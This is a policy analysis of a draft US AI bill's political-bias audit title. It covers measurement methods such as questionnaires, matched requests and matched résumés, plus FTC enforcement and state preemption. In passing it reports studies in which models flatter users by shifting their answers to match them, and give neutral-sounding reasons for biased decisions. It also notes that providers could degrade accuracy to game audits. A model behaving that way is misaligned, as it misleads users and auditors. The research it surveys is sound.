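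In The National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker had raised similar concerns about the December outline. It asked who would conduct the audits, what methods they would use, and whether a change of administration could turn enforcement into a weapon. The March text answers only the first question, by assigning the audits to independent third parties. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* made a similar complaint about Trump's orders, which it said left developers "to guess what will satisfy the new contracting standards". Vagueness can make a law unconstitutional, but it is a drafting problem even in a law that a court would uphold.

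The best reply is that Congress often passes broad language and leaves others to make it precise. The Federal Trade Commission Act long prohibited "unfair" practices without defining them, and the FTC and the courts filled in the meaning case by case. A closer example is New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, which required yearly bias audits. A city agency then wrote rules specifying which ratios auditors had to calculate. The FTC could publish something similar for political bias, and auditors could agree on common tests.

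This reply is reasonable, but it fits Title VIII less well than those laws. New York's law required auditors to examine race and sex, so the agency had to supply only the method. Section 801 leaves open both what kind of bias to look for and how to find it. Courts would also have few chances to help define bias. They clarified "unfair" by deciding whether companies had acted unfairly. But a biased system does not violate Title VIII, so judges would mostly interpret the term in disputes about whether an audit was adequate.

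The draft also doesn't direct the FTC to define political bias, although it gives the agency similar work on chatbot safeguards and children's safety. Borrowing a sentence from either of those titles would address much of the objection to the lack of a definition.

### When the evidence favours one side

A definition would still have to deal with cases where fair treatment and accuracy seem to conflict. Suppose a school uses AI to grade essays on the 2020 presidential election. One pupil writes that Joe Biden won, and another writes that fraud changed the outcome and Donald Trump really won. The essays are equally well organized, but a competent grader would take marks off the second because its claim is false. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits alleging fraud or other irregularities, and recounts in contested states confirmed Biden's victory.

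An auditor who compared only the grades would see a pupil lose marks for an opinion much more common among Republicans. The gap in grades would look like viewpoint discrimination, and the simplest way to close it would be to stop correcting the error.

A better test would check whether the grader is equally strict with false claims that appeal to the other side. Some Democrats came to believe that Russia altered vote counts in 2016 to elect Trump, though investigators found no evidence of this. A grader would be biased if it penalized the claim about 2020 but not the one about 2016. If it penalized both, it would be working correctly, even if it corrected one party's supporters more often because more of them had repeated a false claim.

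This works when the facts are clear. It also helps to separate facts from values. A grader can treat Biden's win as a fact and stay neutral on whether voters should show photo ID. But many political arguments mix the two. Whether a higher minimum wage is good policy depends partly on how many jobs it would eliminate, and economists disagree about that. Someone has to decide which claims are settled enough for a machine to mark an answer wrong for contradicting them. Under section 801, that would be an auditor the provider has hired.

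Title XVI lists truthfulness and historical accuracy alongside ideological neutrality, although it doesn't explain which should prevail when they conflict. Title VIII never mentions accuracy. That is odd for a bill written to carry out Trump's AI policy, because in his December 2025 executive order he objected that Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. A company that wanted an audit to find no political bias would also be tempted to make its AI less accurate. For example, it could satisfy a careless auditor by having its essay grader treat the winner of the 2020 election as a matter of opinion.

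## How an auditor could measure political bias

Title VIII doesn't prescribe a test for political bias, so an auditor would have to borrow one from researchers. Researchers mostly use four methods: giving a model a political questionnaire, sending it matched requests from opposing sides and comparing the answers, asking people from both parties to rate its answers, and submitting records that differ only in a political cue. The first three mainly detect slanted answers. Only the matched records test for unequal judgement, which is closer to the wording of section 801 and to the high-risk uses it names, but researchers have rarely used them to test for party bias.

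### Political questionnaires

Much of the research on slant relies on quizzes written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Researchers score the answers and average them to place a model on a left-right scale. Hartmann and colleagues used the quiz in 2023 to place ChatGPT on the libertarian left. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of later work that audits frequently report a left-liberal tilt, though the result varies with topic, wording and model.

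The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. For the survey questions, they could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three. On the 293 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 75–82% of the time.

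Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated 500 of the more partisan survey questions with one sentence added at the start: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, and all six models were then closer to Republicans overall. A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised the share only to 85–93%.

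Their explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when the prompt didn't say who was asking. The models nearly always described the questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. If this explanation is right, a standard audit partly measures how a model responds to a presumed academic.

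This is good evidence that a single score is not a fixed property of a model, but it doesn't explain away the left lean. Törnberg and Schimmel also presented the asker as a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The answers given to the student barely differed from the default, and those given to the other two moved less than a tenth as far to the right as those given to the Republican. If the lean came mainly from models tailoring their answers to academics, presenting the asker as a retiree should have made more difference. Some of the large shift for the Republican probably comes from following instructions, because a model could easily interpret the added sentence as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this "almost certainly contributes".

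A model's measured bias also depends on how the questions are asked. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports the Political Compass results of eight open models under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other details. Most of the models still leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted their positions considerably. Two honest auditors could therefore get different results for the same model. An auditor who used a questionnaire would need to average over many versions of it and report how widely the results varied.

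The quiz also has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, by Törnberg and Schimmel's count, so a model that tends to agree with everything would score slightly to the right. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and compare the answers with the parties' recorded votes, which avoids depending on a quiz-writer's choices. An American auditor could do the same with votes in Congress, but the model would still be choosing from a short list, which is not how people use an essay grader or a chatbot.

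### Ordinary writing requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* with prompts closer to everyday use. They collected real requests for writing help, removed the subject to leave templates such as "write a blog about", and combined 3,916 templates with 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, making about 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 636,000 prompts and used one of the eight, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to classify each answer as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

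With the neutral wording, every model took a consistent position on at least 70% of the issues, though sometimes that position was neutral. GPT-4o-mini, for example, nearly always wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which also divides Americans. For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17. On some issues the models went further than either party's voters. For instance, they consistently opposed the death penalty, while Democrats were almost evenly split on it.

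The comparison with voters is the weakest part of the study, since iSideWith's users are volunteers and 20 issues may not represent American politics. The rest is stronger, because the prompts came from real users and the pattern held across a thousand templates for each issue. The study also found that the more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely critical text when prompted for one. A slant in the default answer can therefore mean worse service for users who want to argue the other side.

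### Matched requests from opposing sides

An auditor can measure that difference in service directly with matched requests, which differ only in their politics. For example, the auditor could ask a model for one essay defending Republican health policy and another defending Democratic health policy, then compare their quality. The auditor doesn't have to decide which policy is right or where the political centre lies.

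The largest published test of this kind is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers engaged helpfully with their requests, in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic also measured how often the models refused and how often their answers acknowledged opposing views.

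Anthropic graded its own product and its competitors', which is an obvious concern. It checked part of the results by having GPT-5 grade them too, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs of answers, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but two AI graders can make the same mistake. The two graders disagreed most about the model with the worst score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

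AI graders may also misjudge political slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to label news articles often classed neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two essays is probably easier than placing an article on a political scale, but an auditor should still have people from different parties check a sample of the grades.

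The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The headline score measures how often a model treats the two sides alike, but not which side gets the better answer. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to report both.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

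- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and says GPT-5's bias scores are about 30% lower than those of its predecessors. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

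That last result is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions differ in more than their slant. On immigration, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. A difference in the scores could come from the questions as easily as from the model.

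OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show any sign of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. A provider could calculate its rate the same way in a report to the FTC, so an auditor should insist on a rate for political questions alone.

### Ratings by people of both parties

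An auditor could also let users decide what counts as slanted. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed Americans the answers in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people.

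Harrison (2025) reported for Stanford, in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that people saw nearly all of the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a left slant in those of seven. This agreement between parties is the most persuasive part of the study, because if only Republicans had seen a slant, their ratings might have reflected only how far the answers were from their own views.

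OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which people rated as close to neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second, although xAI advertises its lack of bias. People saw one answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning. It called for abolishing the death penalty because the punishment gives people no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

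This method's weakness is that people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Hall told Harrison that what users see as neutral may not be factually correct, and that some facts or principles may need to outweigh perceptions. People also seem to respond to tone. When the researchers told models to be neutral, their answers contained more words like "balance" and "complex", and people rated them less biased and of higher quality. A company that trained its model to do well in such ratings might teach it to hedge about everything.

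Hall considers surveys of this size too expensive to repeat regularly, but every provider of a high-risk system would need an audit each year.

### How far the methods agree

The evidence that leading models lean left in American terms is strong, at least for the 2024 and 2025 models that researchers have tested most. Questionnaires, writing tasks and human ratings have different weaknesses, but all three show a left lean. Most of the models tested have since been replaced, so these studies don't establish that today's models lean as far.

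The methods agree much less about which models are worst. Törnberg and Schimmel and Anthropic tested several of the same models or close relatives, and the order almost reverses:

| Model | Political Compass score (−2 is far left, +2 far right) | Even-handedness with matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | −1.23 (Flash) | 97% (Pro) |
| GPT-5 | Between −1.18 and −1.10 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Between −1.18 and −1.10 | 94% |
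| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.42 | 66% |

Llama 4 was the closest to the centre on the quiz but by far the least even-handed in Anthropic's matched test. Gemini was joint furthest to the left on the quiz, but it came first in Anthropic's test, and people in the Stanford study rated Google's models as the least slanted. This may be partly because the tests used different versions of Gemini, but they also measure different things. A quiz measures which side a model picks when it has to choose. A model can lean to one side on a quiz and still help both sides equally well, which is what a matched test measures. A provider that could choose its own test could therefore easily find one that made its model look good.

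No neutral standard can settle which test is right. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a moderate answer is itself a political position and that silence tends to favour the stronger side. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, some of which conflict. For example, "uniform neutrality" means giving everyone the same answer, whatever their politics, while "reflective neutrality" means matching each user's leanings. The models that shifted to conservative answers for a self-described Republican did badly by the uniform standard and rather well by the reflective one. The word "discrimination" in section 801 fits the uniform standard better, since a model that adapts to users' politics treats them differently on that basis.

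Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort models' answers by approach. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 75% of the time, so its own score deserves some caution. When Törnberg and Schimmel made GPT-4o choose from fixed answers, it leaned left like the other models.

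### Where the slant comes from

Researchers know less about what causes the slant. Meta's explanation, that the internet supplies left-leaning training text, is plausible but hard to test from outside because companies rarely publish their training data. Röttger and colleagues found that eight models from four developers had nearly identical slants. This suggests a shared cause, such as similar text or training methods, and is evidence against the idea that one company's staff wrote their politics into its product. The main exception was Alibaba's Qwen, which was more favourable than the others to China's political system, so a developer's circumstances can also affect a model's slant.

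Later training probably adds to the lean. After a model has learned from raw text, developers fine-tune it, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In comparisons, models generally lean more liberal after fine-tuning than before. This can happen without anyone intending it. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to be truthful also tended to lean left. They suggest that a general instruction to encourage fairness and kindness could lead a model to support same-sex marriage, but they couldn't rule out other explanations.

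System prompts have the clearest effect, because anyone can change one and compare the results. In the Stanford study, a short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw, and Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. An auditor therefore has to test the product with the system prompt used in practice. An auditor who tests only the underlying model could miss a slant that an employer or school has added, or find one that it has removed.

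Researchers have also begun to study models' internal activity. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in one model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the pattern changed what the model wrote. This shows that the model represents party and that the representation affects its output, but not whether the slant came from the training text or from fine-tuning. An auditor could use this method only with access to the model's internals, which section 801 might provide.

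### Matched records that differ in a political cue

None of this shows whether a hiring tool would reject an applicant for being a Republican. A model could write glowing essays about carbon taxes and still judge applicants fairly, or write balanced essays and judge applicants unfairly. To test this, an auditor would make two copies of a résumé, add a Democratic cue to one and a Republican cue to the other, and compare the decisions. Economists have long used this method to study racial discrimination by human employers.

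The closest published test is *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added a sentence to résumés saying the applicant was proud to volunteer for the Democratic or the Republican Party, then asked models whether each résumé suited a job in information technology, teaching or construction. The first version of Claude favoured Democrats. GPT-3.5 did so only for teaching jobs, where it recognized suitable Democrats 30 percentage points more often than suitable Republicans. Google's Bard showed no such gap.

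Those models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about today's hiring tools. They do show that a political cue can make a large difference in some models but not in others, since it made no large difference when Bard was given the same résumés. The bias also mostly disappeared when the models judged a summary they had written of each résumé, which suggests that a product's design can matter as much as the model inside it. But the researchers tested whether the models judged a résumé to fit a type of job. A real screener decides which of many suitable people to interview, and party might matter more or less in that decision.

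Newer experiments have mostly focused on race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they gave leading models a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. An auditor who tested a screener for political bias with a simple prompt might likewise miss a bias that appears with a real employer's instructions.

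The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that plainly depended on race or gender, so the auditor has to compare the decisions themselves rather than rely on the models' explanations.

An auditor also can't assume that a result from one generation of models holds for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models with matched résumés. The only model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, much as human employers have in field experiments, but the direction of discrimination shifted in later models. The paper links this change to developers' fine-tuning.

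How candidates are presented to the screener also affects the result. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, describes an experiment in which models chose women more often when comparing a man and a woman side by side, but came close to parity when rating each résumé alone. The order of the candidates also had an effect. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model given two equally qualified candidates should decline to choose. An auditor should copy the employer's procedure and swap the order of the candidates.

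Many employers' audits instead compare how often a tool selects real applicants from different groups. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* reports that the usual measure, the adverse impact ratio, was too imprecise to support firm conclusions in one study, so the researchers turned to matched applications. A more basic problem with using real applicants to measure political bias is that employers seldom know how they vote. Matched applications avoid this problem because the auditor writes the political details into them.

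Political cues are hard to choose because they can also convey other information. A line about organizing volunteers for a party also shows management experience, and membership in a gun-rights group may suggest where someone lives. The two cues should therefore describe the same work at the same level, and the auditor should use several pairs. A copy with no political cue is also worth including, because a screener might mark down everyone who mentions politics. That would produce no gap between the parties but could still count as discrimination against people with political views.

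### A worked example

Suppose an auditor gives a résumé screener 2,000 matched pairs of résumés, with a Democratic cue in one version and a Republican cue in the other. The screener advances only the Democratic version in 180 pairs and only the Republican version in 120. It treats both versions alike in the other 1,700.

The gap is (180 − 120) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of Democrats. Only the 300 one-sided pairs help show whether chance could have produced this gap. If the screener had no party preference, those pairs should split about evenly, like 300 coin tosses, and a split as uneven as 180 to 120 would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

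To estimate the size of the gap, the auditor needs its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another:

√(180 + 120 − (180 − 120)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.0086

The standard error is about 0.86 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimated difference gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 4.7 points. Since the interval excludes zero, the auditor has good evidence that the screener treats the two cues differently.

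The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 2,000 pairs from 50 original résumés, pairs from the same résumé would tend to give similar results, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. The result applies only to the cues, jobs and version of the screener that the auditor tested.

The conclusion depends heavily on sample size. With 200 pairs that split 18 to 12, the gap would still be 3 points, but the interval would run from about −2.4 to 8.4, and the auditor could report no clear evidence of bias. With 200,000 pairs and the same proportion of one-sided results, even a gap of 0.3 points would be distinguishable from chance. Testing many jobs separately risks finding bias where there is none, because about one in twenty tests will be significant at the usual 5% level even if the screener is fair.

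The 3-point difference doesn't show whether the screener passed, because the draft sets no threshold. An auditor who took the instruction to detect "any" discrimination literally would report the difference. Veldanda and colleagues used 15% as their threshold for a notable gap, which a 3-point difference might not reach. As a rule of thumb for race and sex, American employment regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

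The result under that rule depends on how many people the screener advances overall. If it advanced both versions in 500 of the pairs, the rates would be 34% for the Democratic versions and 31% for the Republican ones. The screener would pass, because the lower rate is about 91% of the higher, which is above four-fifths. If it advanced both versions in only 20 pairs, the rates would be 10% and 7%. The gap would still be 3 points, but the screener would fail because the lower rate is only 70% of the higher.

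## How the audit duty would be enforced

Under section 801(c), only the FTC would enforce the audit duty. The section treats any violation of Title VIII as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which would let the agency seek a fine for a first offence. When a company breaks the general ban on deception in section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company first, and can seek a fine only if the company then disobeys the order.

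The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, which the FTC set in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). Agencies normally raise their penalties for inflation every year, but they made no adjustment for 2026, according to a Federal Maritime Commission notice about its own fines (Federal Register, 2026).

A single penalty of that size could easily be less than the price of an audit. But the FTC Act counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a report 100 days late could in theory cost a company $5.3 million, and a report a year late could cost $19.4 million. A federal judge would set the actual amount and would have to consider how blameworthy the company was and its ability to pay.

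To obtain a fine, the FTC would also have to show that the company knew it was breaking the rule, or that the violation should have been obvious, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains. This requirement matters more than usual because Title VIII leaves so much undefined. A company whose software the FTC had never designated as high-risk could argue that it had no reason to think it needed an audit. An employer using a vendor's résumé screener could say that it thought the vendor was the "provider". Either argument might defeat a fine, but the FTC could still ask a court to order the audit, which doesn't require the same proof.

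The FTC could seek these fines from a provider that commissioned no audit, withheld relevant material from the auditor, lied to the auditor or sent no report. Misstating the results would probably also be a violation, since the provider would not really have reported "the results of such audit". Bias itself is not a violation, so a company with a badly biased résumé screener would owe nothing under Title VIII if it met the audit and reporting requirements. A company that sent its report late could owe millions of dollars even if its screener were fair.

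### Providers beyond the FTC's reach

The draft from Senator Blackburn's office has the FTC enforce Title VIII with "the same jurisdiction, powers, and duties" that it has under the FTC Act. The FTC could therefore demand documents, but the Act's limits on its jurisdiction would also apply. The Act exempts banks, savings institutions and federal credit unions, as well as common carriers, such as telephone companies, when they act as carriers. It also excludes most nonprofits, because it covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members'.

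Section 801 applies to "each provider", so a bank that built its own résumé screener would have to audit it, but the FTC could not punish the bank for refusing. The same is true of a nonprofit university that wrote its own software for ranking applicants. The FTC could probably act against a telephone company over its hiring tool, because hiring is not a carrier service. When any of these organizations buys its software from an ordinary company, the gap matters less, because the FTC could pursue the vendor.

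The draft expressly includes federal agencies among the "covered entities" that must train their staff in AI ethics, but the FTC Act gives the FTC no power to fine another part of the government. An agency that skipped the training would break the law but face no penalty under Title VIII.

These limits don't always stop the FTC from investigating. In 2025, the agency demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media. The group had to go to court to argue that its nonprofit status put it outside the FTC's jurisdiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

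### Lawsuits by states and individuals

Unlike Titles I and VII, which cover chatbots and product liability, Title VIII does not let state attorneys general or private individuals sue. If a biased AI screener rejected a Republican applicant, and its provider had never commissioned an audit, the applicant could only complain to the FTC, which might not act.

The applicant's lawyer might try to use the missed audit in a Title VII lawsuit through section 711(b)(4), which concerns when a product is "defective". American courts often treat a product that violates a safety law as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. The lawyer would argue that section 801 is a safety law meant to reduce the risk of political discrimination, so an unaudited screener is defective.

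This argument would probably fail. Section 801 requires a yearly audit rather than regulating how the provider builds the product, and its purpose is to detect discrimination, which differs from safety in the ordinary sense. The applicant would also struggle to show that the missed audit caused the rejection, because Title VIII would have allowed the provider to leave the screener unchanged even if an audit had found the bias. The missed audit might still help the applicant as evidence of carelessness.

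Title VII would be more useful to someone like Robby Starbuck, whom AI models have falsely accused of crimes. Section 702 lists "reputational injury" among the harms that can support a lawsuit, so he would not have to prove political bias or point to a missed audit. He would have four years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Many states allow only a year or two for defamation. He could sue both the developer of a model and the company that used it in a product if each contributed to the harm. That would matter for a model like Gemma, which other companies have built into their applications.

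The plaintiff would still have to argue that the product itself was at fault, not just that the sentence was false. Google would repeat its argument that every language model hallucinates, and the plaintiff could cite Gemini's accurate answer about Blackburn as evidence that a safer design was available.

Blackburn herself might have a harder time. A politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Supreme Court applied the same standard in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), when a famous preacher sued for emotional distress over a parody. A court might well extend that standard to a public figure's product liability claim over false statements.

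### What the FTC could do with an unflattering report

A company with a biased product faces a larger threat from the FTC's power to pursue deception under section 5 of the FTC Act than from Title VIII itself. Section 801(c) preserves that power, along with all of the FTC's other powers. For example, a company might advertise its AI civics tutor as politically neutral, then find in its audit that the tutor argues much better for one party's policies than for the other's. The company would have complied with Title VIII, but its audit would give the FTC evidence that the advertising may be false.

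FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has tried a similar argument with less evidence. In February 2026 he wrote to Apple about claims that Apple News kept right-leaning outlets out of its top stories. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), the conservative group whose study made those claims, Ferguson accepted that the First Amendment protects technology companies' speech but argued that it does not protect "material misrepresentations made to consumers", such as presenting a service as neutral when it is not. Under Title VIII, the FTC would no longer need an advocacy group's study, because companies would have to pay for the research and submit the results.

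A company could avoid that argument by never claiming to be neutral, but the FTC has since proposed a broader theory. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI, and the FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the statement's central claim that consumers reasonably expect AI systems "to produce truthful and accurate outputs". On this view, a company could be deceiving its customers if it steers a system toward an ideological goal without telling them, even if it has never advertised neutrality. The FTC took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

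An audit report alone would rarely prove such a case. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC's proposed policy statement separates deliberate steering from hallucinations, so it would not cover Blackburn's complaint about Gemma unless Google had intended the result. A matched test can show that a tutor favours one side, but not why. The FTC would have to look for the reason in the company's training instructions and internal messages, and the audit would give it grounds to demand them.

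The statement could also apply to a company that made its product less accurate to get a better audit result. For example, if a company stopped its essay grader from correcting false claims about the 2020 election, it would be steering the grader away from accuracy for a reason its customers didn't know about. The FTC has shown more interest in the opposite case. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency warned companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

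A deception case would usually end in an order rather than a fine, so a company would initially risk more money by missing an audit than by misleading customers about bias. But the order could last for years, and each violation of it could cost up to $53,088. Disclosure would be an easy defence, since the statement applies to steering "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications". Some companies might respond to a bad audit by adding a sentence to their terms of service instead of changing the product.

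### What would remain of state laws on AI bias

The bill would leave most state laws on AI bias in force, although Blackburn has promoted it as a single national rulebook. Title VIII has no clause overriding state law, and under section 734, Title VII overrides state law only where the two conflict. Section 1701, the general provision on state law, appears to override state rules on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and on digital replicas, but to spare laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary civil rights statutes.

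A state law written specifically for AI bias might not qualify as a law that applies to everyone, but it would remain in force unless it conflicted with the federal Act, and Title VIII contains little that it could conflict with. An employer in New York City could have its hiring software audited for race and sex bias under the city's law and for political bias under section 801.

State and local law could give the federal audits some of the legal force that Title VIII does not. For example, a rejected applicant in the District of Columbia could sue under the District's ban on discrimination by political affiliation and ask the court to order the company to hand over its audit report. The report's findings might then help the applicant win, even if they had no consequences under Title VIII.

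The FTC's proposed statement is more hostile to state bias laws than Blackburn's draft is. In it, the FTC says Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output, and argues that federal law would override such a law where the two conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that Colorado revised the law after Trump's December 2025 executive order singled it out. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over the law in April 2026.

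The argument against Colorado looks weak. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls the statement fairly aggressive about deception but finds no serious argument in it for overriding state laws. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts, so a state could keep enforcing its law until a judge ruled otherwise.

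### The FTC's record on alleged political bias

The pressure created by the audit reports would depend on how the FTC used them. The agency has energetically pursued alleged bias against conservatives since Ferguson became chair in January 2025. In February 2025, he opened an inquiry into social media companies' decisions to remove posts and ban users. MediaPost's *FTC Investigates 'Censorship' By Social Platforms* quotes him as calling censorship by technology companies "not just un-American" but "potentially illegal".

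The inquiry's legal basis is doubtful. Lambert and Cooper (2026), in *Fake News*, argue that the campaign is unjustified as policy and likely to fail in court. They dispute its premise that the major platforms systematically suppress conservative posts without good reason. Ferguson has since extended the campaign from social media to Apple News and AI, and the FTC has also targeted organizations that rate or criticize the media.

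In May 2025 the FTC demanded records from Media Matters, which had reported in 2023 that advertisements for major brands appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. The FTC said it was investigating whether the group had colluded with advertisers in a boycott. It asked for financial records and communications. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), it also asked for every study the group had made of social media advertising, with the data and code needed to reproduce each one.

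Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's journalism. In October an appeals court refused to lift the block. Two of the three judges pointed out that the demand didn't identify any law that Media Matters might have broken, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

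The appeals court heard arguments on 13 April 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, and the FTC withdrew the demand three days later. The FTC said that settlements with the advertising companies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused it of trying to avoid losing. The two sides settled on 4 May, and according to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised never to send the group a substantially similar demand. The appeals court therefore never made a final ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated.

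This may reassure AI companies, since a court stopped the FTC within three months of the demand. But an investigation can be expensive even if it never leads to a charge. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, handed over more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten working sessions with the FTC before the agency dropped a similar demand, also in April 2026.

Title VIII would also put the FTC in a stronger position than it had against Media Matters. If an audit found that a company's product favoured one party, the agency could cite the finding, name section 5 as the law it suspected the company of breaking, and demand related documents. A court would find it harder to treat that demand as retaliation, even if the FTC's real motive was political.

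The FTC does not need Title VIII to investigate AI companies. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, though *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) describes the subject as risks to consumers, not political bias. Ferguson has also argued for limits on the agency's power over AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He warned that punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool could discourage innovation (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, 2026). His position on ideological steering may be consistent with this, because the accusation there is that the company itself deceived its customers.

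### Presidential control and the date of the first reports

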